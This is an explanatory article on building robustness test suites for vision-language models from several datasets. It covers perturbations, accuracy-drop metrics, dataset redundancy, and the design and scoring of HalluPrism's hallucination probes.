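# Building test suites from several datasets to measure the robustness of multimodal models

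## What is a multi-dataset robustness suite?

A multi-dataset robustness suite is a set of tests for AI models that answer from several kinds of input at once, most often an image and a question. Its builders take test questions from several published datasets, change the images or the wording in controlled ways, and measure how many correct answers a model loses. Many of the changes, such as a slight blur, a typing error or a poor crop, would hardly trouble a person, but some lower models' scores considerably. In *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), the openly available model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on clean images from one dataset. The worst of the mild image changes lowered that score by 8.3 percentage points, and the worst change at any strength lowered it by 30.2.

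### What the model takes in and returns

The most common multimodal model is the vision-language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) defines it as a function that takes visual and textual inputs and produces an output, often text. Most such models have three parts. A visual encoder cuts the picture into small patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A language model turns the words of the question into vectors and later generates the answer piece by piece. A fusion mechanism connects the two so that the language model can use the image vectors while generating the answer.

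Blur affects the model's answer through the image encoder, while a typing error affects it through the text. The language model can also sometimes guess correctly without the image, using what it learned from its training text. Many researchers therefore add a run with the image removed to compute how much the image contributes (the visual gain).

Multimodal models differ in their inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* accepts text and images and returns text. Gemini Omni Flash accepts text, images, audio and video, and creates video, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026). Robustness suites mostly test visual question answering, a simpler task in which the model receives an image and a question and returns a short text answer.

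### Items, conditions and the accuracy drop

An item is one test question with its image and its reference answer, which counts as correct. A dataset is a published collection of items with its own scoring rule, and many datasets are also called benchmarks. A suite puts several datasets, or parts of them, under one protocol, so that every model receives the same items with the same changes.

A perturbation is a controlled change to an input, usually one that should not change the correct answer. Most perturbations have a severity, or strength setting, such as the width of a blur. In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) number severities from 1 to 5, with 0 for the unchanged image. These numbers only rank the strengths of a single perturbation, so severity 3 of fog and severity 3 of blur may not be equally hard.

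A condition is one perturbation at one severity, or one combination of perturbations, and the number of conditions grows quickly. Saxena and colleagues ran 42 image perturbations at three severities each, plus seven that are either on or off, such as flipping the image, for a total of 133 conditions. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) used only five image perturbations and five text perturbations, each at four severities, which gives 20 image-only and 20 text-only conditions. It also paired every image condition with every text condition, which adds 400 joint conditions.

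In an invented example, a test item consists of a photograph of a blue mug beside a white kettle, the question "What colour is the mug?" and the reference answer "blue". In the clean run, the model receives the original photograph and returns "The mug is blue." A scoring program reduces this sentence to "blue", compares it with the reference answer and marks the item correct. For the blurred run, the researcher applies a Gaussian blur, a filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and leaves the question unchanged. The model now returns "grey". A person looking at the blurred photograph can still tell that the mug is blue, so the reference answer is still correct and the program marks the item wrong.

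Clean accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly with unaltered input. For a dataset of N items, Saxena and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,g(M(I_i,Q_i)) = y_i\,\right]$$

Here I and Q are the image and question of item i, M(I, Q) is the model's response, g is the rule that extracts an answer from the response, and y is the reference answer. The term in square brackets counts 1 when the extracted answer matches the reference and 0 when it does not. Accuracy under a condition c uses the same sum with the perturbed input in place of the original. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two, in percentage points:

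$$\Delta_c = \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_c$$

Suppose the suite holds ten items, including the mug. The model answers eight correctly on the clean run and six on the blurred run, so its accuracy drops 20 points, from 80% to 60%. This could happen because two items went from correct to wrong, or because three did and one went from wrong to correct. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, call these changes harmful flips and corrections. The drop is always the rate of harmful flips minus the rate of corrections, which in the second case is 30 points minus 10. Calculating the two rates requires keeping both the clean and blurred answers for each item.

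Drop and accuracy can also rank models differently. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first only 5, but the second is still more accurate after the change. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust, though someone choosing a model to use might reasonably prefer the second.

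A model can handle each perturbation alone but fail when they are combined. Wan and Wang gave Qwen2.5-VL an item whose correct answer was "black". The model still answered correctly when they either blurred the image slightly or swapped look-alike characters in the question, the kind of error that text-scanning software makes. When they made both changes, it answered "brown".

### Two meanings of robustness

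Researchers use the word "robustness" for two measurements. One is performance on unedited photographs that come from other sources, show other settings or contain unusual examples. Taori and colleagues call this kind of difference a natural distribution shift. One example is ImageNet-A, which *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) used in an audit of 22 vision-language models. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 ordinary photographs that a standard image classifier consistently got wrong, with little confidence in the correct label, although people name about 90% of them correctly.

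The other measurement is stability under a known change to the same item, as with the mug. This is convenient because each item serves as its own comparison. When accuracy falls on a new set of photographs, the photographs may be harder or the labels worse, so Taori and colleagues used only natural test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed. When accuracy falls on blurred copies of the same photographs, neither explanation applies. However, a suite of perturbations covers only the changes that its builders thought of and could program.

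Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions and found little or no transfer from stability under programmed changes to performance on naturally different data. Their classifiers date from 2020 or earlier and did not take questions as input, so the result is a reason for caution about current multimodal models rather than direct evidence about them. More recently, Wei and colleagues studied whether programmed changes can identify the images that classifiers are likely to get wrong. They corrupted images digitally, noted which ones gave 44 classifiers trouble, and then tested the classifiers on photographs of the same images taken from screens and prints. The fifth of the images ranked riskiest by the digital test accounted for 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture, compared with 58% and 36% when the images were ranked by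 the classifier's confidence on the clean version. Programmed changes can therefore help identify fragile images, even if they are a poor guide to which model will be most robust on new data.

Suites of this kind do not measure resistance to deliberate attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a list of common changes, which are the same for every classifier. Adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker can find for that specific classifier. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Jia and colleagues tested CLIP, a widely used image-text model, and found that versions hardened against attacks did worse on ImageNet-A than the ordinary versions.

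### From one image dataset to several multimodal ones

Testing models with graded perturbations began in image classification, where a model only has to name what a picture shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions came from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), and each type had five severities, for a total of 75 conditions. They found that although error on clean images had fallen from 43.5% with the AlexNet classifier to 23.9% with ResNet-50, relative robustness, meaning how much accuracy a classifier loses when the images deteriorate, had barely improved. A companion set, ImageNet-P, measures whether the predicted label stays the same through a sequence of very small changes to an image.

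In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, Li, Gan and Liu (2020) sorted nine existing visual question answering datasets into four types of robustness, without creating any new perturbations. One dataset tested rewording of the question, four tested logical reasoning, two contained edited images, and two had a different mix of answers from the training data. "Robustness" here covered both of the meanings above, as well as difficulty in reasoning. Most of the datasets were scored by accuracy, but the two with edited images were scored by the number of changed answers.

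Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, applied the ImageNet-C approach to both images and text. They tested 12 models on existing datasets for five tasks, including captioning and matching images to sentences, using 17 image perturbations and 16 text perturbations. Unlike blurring an image, changing a few words can change what a sentence means. A program therefore compared each altered sentence with the original and, if their meanings were not similar enough, perturbed the sentence again, up to 100 times. Qiu and colleagues dropped the sentences that still failed.

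In *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (NeurIPS 2023), Chen, Gu and colleagues compared 11 ways of adapting a pre-trained model to a task, using 96 visual and 87 textual corruptions across four datasets. These totals are larger than Qiu and colleagues' 17 and 16 mainly because Chen and colleagues counted every severity separately. They had 20 image methods, 19 of them at five severities plus a blank picture. Counted the same way, Qiu and colleagues had 85 image conditions and 60 text conditions.

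Qiu and colleagues found models more sensitive to image perturbations than to text perturbations, but Chen and colleagues found the reverse. In Chen and colleagues' tests on the dataset VQAv2, a fully retrained model kept about 85% of its clean accuracy under the strongest image corruptions and about 74% under the text corruptions. The studies used different models and mostly different tasks, and some of Chen and colleagues' 35 text methods delete nouns or verbs. Each result depends on how harsh the study's image and text perturbations were, so neither settles whether multimodal models in general are less robust to image or to text perturbations.

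### The choices a builder has to make

Building a suite requires choosing the datasets, the items from each, the perturbations, the scores, and a way to pool the results. These choices can differ widely, as three suites from 2026 with different aims show. Wan and Wang wanted to know which failures go undetected when a model passes a test. Saxena and colleagues compared how model families perform on corrupted images. In *HalluPrism*, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) wanted to distinguish different kinds of error.

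| Choice | Wan and Wang | Saxena and colleagues | Prakash and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | GQA, OK-VQA, VQAv2 | MMBench, MMMU-Pro | HallusionBench, POPE, VSR, VizWiz-VQA |
| Items | 500 from each | 869 and 532, a 20% sample of each | 951, 9,000, 340 and 4,319 |
| Perturbations | 5 image and 5 text, at 4 strengths, alone and in pairs | 49 image changes in 133 conditions | 4 image changes at one strength, a blank image, altered prompts |
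| Main scores | Accuracy; share of passing items that fail in an untested condition | Accuracy drop, average and worst | Changed answers and shifts in confidence |
| Pooling | One pool of 1,500 items for each model | Each dataset separately, averaged over nine models | Each dataset separately, and one pool of all records |

The choice of datasets depends largely on the suite's purpose. Prakash and colleagues chose each dataset to test a particular difficulty: POPE for objects that are not in the picture, VSR for spatial relations such as left and right, and VizWiz-VQA for photographs that may not contain the answer. Wan and Wang excluded VizWiz and datasets about written signs because they planned to corrupt the text of the questions and did not want to confuse the effects of that with problems reading text in the image.

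Many of the other design choices depend on how much computation the tests require. Wan and Wang tested four models on 441 versions of each of 1,500 items, which produced 2,646,000 responses. Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset to limit the computation needed for their 133 conditions.

The way a suite pools results from its datasets can change what its headline figure measures. Prakash and colleagues' four models produced 58,440 records, each of which is one model's output on one item. POPE supplies 62% of them and VSR about 2%. If every record counts equally, the average mostly measures whether models report objects that are not there. Weighting every dataset equally instead gives VSR's 340 items as much influence as POPE's 9,000.

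## Why is one dataset not enough?

The same change to an image can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on one dataset and barely affect it on another. With a single dataset, a researcher who sees a small drop in accuracy cannot tell whether the model is robust to the change or the questions hardly depend on what changed. But many datasets produce much the same ranking of models, so adding more of them can be wasteful.

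### One change, two datasets

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These were five versions of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2 and one of Gemma 3. Each model answered the same multiple-choice items with clean images, with no image, and under each of the 133 conditions.

MMBench mostly tests perception, such as comparing the attributes of objects or recognising the style of a picture. MMMU-Pro contains expert questions from 30 subjects, with ten answer options, and usually requires knowledge and reasoning as well as the image. The main results are averages over nine models that answer directly. Saxena and colleagues report separately on the other two, Qwen "Thinking" models that write out their reasoning first.

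Inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, lowered average accuracy by 10.1 points on MMBench but only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. A researcher who tested only on MMMU-Pro would have called inversion nearly harmless, even though it was among the worst changes in the suite on MMBench. The strongest upsampling (enlarging the image and filling in the new pixels by interpolation) was the most damaging condition for all 11 models on MMBench. On MMMU-Pro, the most damaging condition was upsampling for some models and zoom blur or an elastic distortion for others, often in a tie.

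### Reliance on the image, or less room to fall?

Saxena and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the image helps. The visual gain, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy without the image, averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. If the image adds only 12 points, damaging it usually cannot lower accuracy by much more than that.

A rival explanation is that accuracy on MMMU-Pro was already low. The nine models averaged about 88% on clean MMBench images and 36% on MMMU-Pro, so they had fewer correct answers to lose on MMMU-Pro. Guessing can also make a drop look small. In *ChEF* (2023), accuracy on MMBench and another dataset, ScienceQA, fell little under corruption. But random guessing would score 27.6% on MMBench and 35.8% on ScienceQA, and the models' margin above those scores fell considerably.

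The two explanations are hard to separate, because low clean accuracy also limits the visual gain. Without images, the nine models scored about 24% on MMMU-Pro and 41% on MMBench, so MMMU-Pro's small gain does not mean that its questions are easy to answer without the picture. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) found the same pattern in individual items. It counted an item as blind-solvable if models averaged at least two thirds of the full score on it from the text alone. By this measure, 993 of 4,329 MMBench items (23%) were blind-solvable, but only 162 of 1,730 MMMU-Pro items (9%) were. Models fail many MMMU-Pro questions both with and without the picture.

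Saxena and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the rival explanation. If low accuracy were the full explanation, every change should lower accuracy about 0.41 times as much on MMMU-Pro as on MMBench, because that is the ratio of the two accuracies (36/88). The table compares that prediction with the drops they measured for six changes that are either on or off.

| Change to the image | Drop on MMBench | Predicted drop on MMMU-Pro | Measured drop on MMMU-Pro |
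|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Histogram equalisation (evening out brightness) | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Low accuracy is enough to explain the result for the vertical flip, but only part of the gap for colour inversion. The other three changes to colour or tone also lowered accuracy less than predicted. Visual gain alone explains the results no better. It would predict a drop of about 2.6 points on MMMU-Pro for both inversion and the vertical flip, but the actual drop was smaller for inversion and larger for the flip. The kind of visual information that the questions depend on must therefore matter too. Perhaps a labelled diagram stays readable in inverted colours but not upside down, though Saxena and colleagues did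 not test this.

Counting changed answers makes the contrast between MMBench and MMMU-Pro look smaller. Inversion turned correct answers wrong on 12.1% of MMBench items and 3.7% of MMMU-Pro items, or about 14% and 10% of the items that models first answered correctly. The net drop on MMMU-Pro is so small partly because 2.4% of its items went from wrong to correct. The vertical flip had a larger effect on MMMU-Pro, where models lost about 23% of their correct answers, than on MMBench, where they lost about 14%.

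There are two further reasons to be cautious about the figures of 10.1 and 1.4. First, 1.4 points on a sample of 532 items is only about seven items per model. Second, inverting an image's colours can change the correct answer. A blue mug becomes yellow or orange, and a model that answers with the new colour is marked wrong. Some of the loss on MMBench may therefore not be a failure of the models.

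Which dataset causes the smaller drop in accuracy also depends on the model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro images, compared with 35.2% for the version that answers directly. Across all 133 conditions, the Thinking version lost an average of 3.8 points on MMMU-Pro and 3.0 on MMBench, so MMMU-Pro no longer had the smaller drop. The Thinking version's worst drop on MMMU-Pro was 23.1 points, against about 9 for the direct version. A dataset on which weak models lose little may therefore still cause large drops in stronger ones.

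An average for a whole dataset can hide differences between its categories or tasks. Scores on art questions in MMMU-Pro fell by 4.75 points on average, almost as much as the 5.3-point drop in image style, the most affected category in MMBench. In a case study in *VisMoDAl* (2025), an analyst found that artificial snow affected questions about relations between objects more than other tasks. This was one person's exploration of one corruption, so the finding is a hypothesis to test rather than a general result.

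### Could one broad dataset cover everything?

A single dataset could replace several if it included every kind of question. In *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki and Ozawa (2025) looked for such a dataset by training a program to guess which dataset an item came from. They reasoned that items from a comprehensive dataset should be hard to identify, because the other datasets would contain similar ones.

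Suzuki and Ozawa used 16 multiple-choice datasets and 11 with open answers. From each they took 1,000 items for training, or 80% if the dataset had fewer than 1,000. Existing encoders turned the images and texts into vectors, and they trained only a simple linear classifier on top. Given the image and question, it identified the correct multiple-choice dataset 79% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. For the datasets with open answers, accuracy was 99% given the image, question and answer.

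MMStar, which people curated to cover many skills and kinds of image, was the hardest dataset to recognise, but the classifier still identified more than half of its items correctly. Suzuki and Ozawa conclude that no single benchmark covers all the challenges. They also found some overlap between datasets. For example, the classifier mistook some items in OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, for items from DocVQA, a dataset about documents. This is partly because 50 of OCRBench's 1,000 items come from DocVQA.

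The experiment shows that the datasets contain different material, but not that they require different abilities. A classifier can recognise a dataset by its image style or how it phrases questions. Suzuki and Ozawa noticed this problem themselves. OCRBench and OCRVQA both test reading, yet the classifier could easily tell them apart, perhaps because of accidental differences in how their builders collected the items.

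The same paper also shows that such differences can matter little for ranking. Suzuki and Ozawa ranked 27 models on each of 26 datasets and compared each ranking with the average over all 26. AI2D, a collection of questions about science diagrams, is narrow in subject and fairly easy to recognise, but its ranking was similar to the average and closer to it than any other dataset's.

### The evidence for redundancy

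Researchers call a dataset redundant when its results add little to those of other datasets. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) measures this by ranking the models on each dataset, then averaging the correlations between one dataset's ranking and each of the others. A value near 1 means the dataset puts models in nearly the same order as the rest.

The strongest evidence of redundancy here comes from Ok and colleagues, who built a compact suite called PRIMEBench. They tested 30 models on 43 datasets and sorted the datasets into 18 categories, such as chart understanding and spatial reasoning. They then asked how many underlying patterns are needed to reproduce the resulting 30-by-18 table of scores.

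A pattern, or component, assigns a weight to each of the 18 categories. One might raise all the scores together, while another might raise scores on documents and lower those on photographs. Each model has some amount of each component, and adding these up gives its scores. The method, called singular value decomposition, finds the components in order of how much of the table they reproduce. With scores on a common scale, the table S is

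$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{18}\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Here v holds the category weights of component k, u holds the amount that each model has of it, and σ is its overall strength. The "spectral energy" of the table is the sum of the squared strengths, which equals the sum of all the squared scores. The share held by the first five components is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots+\sigma_5^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots+\sigma_{18}^2}=0.976$$

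Five numbers per model, together with the five patterns, are enough to rebuild almost the whole table, with squared errors that add up to 2.4% of the total. Each pattern can mix all 18 categories, so this does not mean that five datasets contain 97.6% of the information or that models have exactly five skills.

The figure is impressive even though some concentration is inevitable. The top five of 18 components always hold at least 28% of the energy, and chance similarities raise that minimum in a table with only 30 models. Ok and colleagues also analysed a public leaderboard with 265 models and 14 datasets. They split the models into three groups by release date, and the top five components held 86% to 89% of the energy in each group. Even five datasets picked at random from this leaderboard ranked the models much as all 14 did, with an average correlation of about 0.97. The correlation is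 partly due to the five being among the 14, but it is still a serious argument against adding datasets without a reason.

Tests of text-only models show the same thing. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed 4,576 language models on six benchmarks and estimated that the six provided only about 1.7 independent signals. BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, had the weakest correlations with the others and so added the most independent information. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) likewise found that 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world differed greatly in how much evidence they added, and that scores on some could be predicted well from scores on the others.

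### Ranking models and finding failures

These findings are compatible with the results on colour inversion, because two datasets can rank models identically even when only one of them reveals a failure. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one dataset and 60%, 50% and 40% on another. The rankings are identical, so one dataset is redundant for ranking the models. Now suppose that inversion lowers every model's score by ten points on the first dataset and one point on the second. The rankings still match, but a researcher who had dropped the first dataset would have missed the failure.

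Ok and colleagues' scores all come from unaltered inputs, so they cannot show whether two datasets would reveal the same failures under blur or inversion. Even on clean inputs, models with similar total scores can make different mistakes. When Ok and colleagues compared how hard each item in their compact suite was for different model families, the correlations between families ranged from only 0.12 to 0.46.

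How redundant datasets are also depends on which models are compared. Ok and colleagues' panel runs from Qwen-VL-Chat, released in 2023, to models from 2026. When some models are much better than others at nearly everything, most datasets will produce the same ranking. The nine directly answering models in Saxena and colleagues' study are closer in ability, and MMMU-Pro and MMBench rank them quite differently. On clean images, InternVL3.5-14B came first on MMMU-Pro but seventh on MMBench, and the rank correlation between the two datasets across all nine models is only about 0.14.

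Saxena and colleagues also report the share of conditions under which each model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Model rankings by this share have a correlation of about 0.60 between the two datasets, which is higher than the correlation for clean performance, though nine models are too few for precise estimates. The redundancy of two datasets on clean scores is therefore a poor guide to their redundancy under perturbation, and can overstate or understate it.

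Other evidence suggests that clean scores and robustness are different things. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test, MMRobustBench, which applied 14 visual corruptions to seven benchmarks and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models and found that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making answers less stable.

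To test directly whether datasets are redundant for measuring robustness, researchers could repeat Ok and colleagues' analysis on a table of accuracy drops, with a column for each combination of dataset and condition. If a few components also reproduced that table, builders could safely leave out many datasets. Until someone runs this test on a broad set of models, a high correlation between clean scores is not enough reason to remove a dataset from a robustness suite.

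Some overlap between datasets is useful. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which studied text-only benchmarks, points out that overlapping tests can reduce random variation in results. If inversion causes a similar loss on two perception datasets from different builders, the cause is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset.

### The price of another dataset

The most obvious drawback of using more datasets is the extra computing. Ok and colleagues estimate that one full run over their 43 datasets takes hundreds of GPU-hours per model, even with clean images only. Repeating it for 133 conditions would take more than ten thousand GPU-hours. Saxena and colleagues used just 1,401 items, but their 135 runs (133 conditions, clean images and no image) required about 189,000 answers from each model. A third dataset with as many items as their MMMU-Pro sample would add another 72,000 answers per model.

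Scores from different datasets are also hard to compare. Ok and colleagues' collection includes datasets that accept only an exact match, document datasets that give partial credit for near-correct spelling, and captioning datasets that count how many words and phrases match a reference caption. For others, a GPT model judges the answers. They converted the item scores to a scale from 0 to 1, but a ten-point loss can still mean different things on different datasets. On one, it may mean that one answer in ten became wrong, and on another, that most captions became slightly less like the reference.

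More datasets also give the builder more freedom to choose a flattering mix. Colour inversion lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. In a suite with three datasets like MMBench and one like MMMU-Pro, the average drop would be 7.9 points. With the proportions reversed, it would be 3.6 for the same models. Ok and colleagues' 18 categories alone allow 8,568 selections of five, and a developer who has seen the results could pick whichever makes a model look best. Builders can limit this freedom by naming the datasets, and the reason for including each one, before they run any models, and by publishing the result for every dataset alongside the average.

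## How is each dataset matched to a weakness?

Prakash and colleagues matched each of the four datasets in HalluPrism (August 2026) to a diagnostic stress, meaning the kind of weakness that its items are likely to expose. They did this to tell apart errors with different causes. A model may give a confident wrong answer about a photograph because the object is too blurred to recognise, because the model guessed from the wording of the question, or because it recognised everything but confused left with right. The researchers tested Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and two versions of LLaVA, one with Mistral as its language model and the other with Vicuna.

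### What the items look like

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supplies test cases for visual illusions and errors about attributes such as size. One question is whether the right orange circle is the same size as the left one. Experts wrote 1,129 yes-or-no questions and edited many of the images so that the correct answer changed. A model that has only memorized a famous illusion should fail on the edited version. One of the benchmark's scores credits a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V, the best model tested, scored 31% on this measure.

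Prakash and colleagues used the 951 HallusionBench items that have an image and scored each one separately, which loses the comparison between versions. They labelled 591 items as tests of object hallucination (reporting things that are not there) and 360 as tests of attribute errors. Guan and colleagues' own categories are the same sizes, with 591 questions that need the image and 360 that have an image but that a well-informed model could answer without it, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas. The new labels therefore seem to rename the old categories. If they do, the question about the circles counts as a test of object hallucination, although the existence of the circles is not in doubt.

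A second set of labels raises a similar doubt. The four models averaged 65.8% on 447 "visual-required" items and 56.3% on 504 "not visual-required" ones. But these counts match the 447 questions Guan and colleagues wrote for original images and the 504 they wrote for edited ones. The gap therefore probably shows that edited images are harder, as the dataset was designed to reveal.

POPE tests whether models claim that absent objects are present. A typical item is a photograph with the question "Is there a chair in the image?" Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, first studied which absent objects models mentioned in their captions. About half were among the ten most common objects in the image collection, and models also tended to add objects that usually appear with those in the picture, such as items found near a dining table.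 POPE therefore has three versions. The absent objects are random in the first, common in the second, and often found with the pictured objects in the third, called "adversarial". Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

According to *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), POPE has six questions for each of 500 images. Its three versions together supply the 9,000 items in HalluPrism. As intended, the four models' average accuracy fell from 90.3% with random objects to 88.3% with common ones and 86.5% with objects that often appear alongside those in the image. However, Prakash and colleagues labelled every error on POPE as object hallucination, even though a model that answers "no" about a chair in the picture has missed an object rather than invented one.

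VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning) tests spatial relations. Each item pairs a photograph with a caption, and the model must judge whether the caption is true. *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models* (2024) gives the false caption "The cat is inside the toilet" as an example and reports that people answer 95.4% of items correctly. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2022) explains that annotators wrote the captions from a template with a fixed list of relations, 66 of which appear in the final dataset. The template kept annotators from describing other differences between images. HalluPrism uses 340 of these items. Qwen3-VL scored 87.4% on them, while LLaVA-Vicuna scored 51.5%, about what guessing would achieve.

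VizWiz-VQA supplies poor photographs and unanswerable questions. Blind people took the pictures and asked questions they wanted answered. Gurari, Li and colleagues point out in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) that these photographers cannot check whether a picture is sharp, well lit or even shows the right thing. About 28% of the questions in the original dataset cannot be answered from the image. Prakash and colleagues used 4,319 validation items, of which 32% were unanswerable. They told models to reply "unanswerable" to these and to answer the rest in one or two words. The models scored 77.4% on the unanswerable questions and 45.9% on the answerable ones.

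### Three scores for one answer

HalluPrism's three scores, each from 0 to 1, describe how an answer responds to probes, which are inputs changed to show what the answer depends on. Unlike most perturbations, a probe may change the correct answer. V measures sensitivity to a degraded image, L measures how much confidence remains when the image is blank, and A measures instability in how the model connects the words to the image.

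All three use the model's confidence, c. A model assigns a probability to each piece, or token, of its answer. For an answer of N tokens, c is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

$$c=(p_1p_2\cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

For V, Prakash and colleagues blur the image, crop it to the middle half of its width and height, darken it to 30% of its brightness, and add random noise. They record the share of these four versions on which the answer changes, f, and the average change in confidence in either direction, d. Then

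$$V=0.6f+0.4\min(2d,1)$$

For L, they replace the image with a uniform blank one and keep the question. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$L=\min\left(\frac{c_{\mathrm{blank}}}{c_{\mathrm{clean}}},1\right)$$

For A, they first recheck the grounding, meaning whether the answer rests on what the image shows. They ask the model to describe the image in one sentence and then answer the question again. The recheck score is

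$$P_g=0.5f_g+\min(d_g,0.5)$$

where f_g is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not, and d_g is the change in confidence. If the text contains a suitable relation, they also swap it, for example from "left of" to "right of". P_r is 1 if the model gives the same answer to both captions and 0 if its answer changes. Then

$$A=\begin{cases}0.4P_g+0.6P_r & \text{with a relation swap}\\ P_g & \text{without one}\end{cases}$$

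Suppose a photograph shows a blue mug to the left of a white kettle, with the caption "The mug is to the left of the kettle." A hypothetical model might respond as follows.

| Input | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original image and caption | True | 0.90 |
| Blurred image | True | 0.70 |
| Cropped image | False | 0.60 |
| Darkened image | True | 0.85 |
| Noisy image | True | 0.80 |
| Blank image | False | 0.81 |
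| Original image, described first | True | 0.80 |
| Original image, "right of" in the caption | True | 0.90 |

One of the four degraded images changes the answer, so f is 0.25. The changes in confidence are 0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, so d is 0.1625. V is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.325, or 0.28. L is 0.81 / 0.90, or 0.90. The recheck changes the confidence by 0.10 but not the answer, so P_g is 0.10. The model's answers place the mug both left and right of the kettle, so P_r is 1. A is then 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.64.

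In this example L is high even though the blank image changed the answer. L compares only the two confidences, so a high L does not show that the model would have given the same answer without the original image. Prakash and colleagues also tried a stricter version of L that is zero whenever the answer changes, so it would be zero here.

Even a perfect model would have a high L on POPE. A blank image contains no chair, so a model that confidently answers "yes" to a photograph of a chair and "no" to the blank image is correct both times, but its L is close to 1. A perfect model would also give the same answer to both images on about half of the items, because half of the questions ask about objects that are absent from the photograph. In HalluPrism, each of the four models did so on 53% to 57% of items. The blank image therefore reveals little about guessing on POPE, although Prakash and colleagues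 chose the dataset partly for this probe.

V has a similar problem on VizWiz-VQA, where it averaged between 0.19 and 0.30, depending on the model. It never exceeded 0.16 on any other dataset. The higher averages could reflect the answer format rather than how easily poor photographs are damaged further. A yes-or-no answer can change in only one way, but a short free answer can change to many different words, and HalluPrism counts any new wording as a changed answer, ignoring only capitals and punctuation. Within VizWiz-VQA, V averaged 0.289 on answerable questions and only 0.124 on unanswerable ones, even though the unanswerable ones would be expected to have the worst photographs. A model that replies "unanswerable" to the original photograph will usually do so for a blurred copy too.

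### Why only VSR has a relation swap

Three of the four probes work on any item with an image.

| Probe | Score | HallusionBench | POPE | VSR | VizWiz-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four degraded images | V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blank image | L | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grounding recheck | A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relation swap | A | No | No | Yes | No |
| Answers needed per item | | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

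A program can swap a relation only if it can find one in the text and has a replacement for it. This is easy with VSR, which uses a template and a fixed list of relations. POPE's questions are only about whether an object is present, and VizWiz-VQA's rarely contain a relation that a program could reverse. Some HallusionBench questions make comparisons, such as whether one line is longer than another, but they do not follow a common template.

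Without the swap, the invented answer about the mug would have an A of 0.10 instead of 0.64, so Prakash and colleagues advise against comparing A between VSR and the other datasets.

The swap also assumes that the correct answer changes, which is often untrue. P_r treats an unchanged answer as an error, but both captions can be false. If the mug is directly in front of the kettle, it is neither to the kettle's left nor to its right, and a model that correctly answers "false" twice gets the worst possible P_r.

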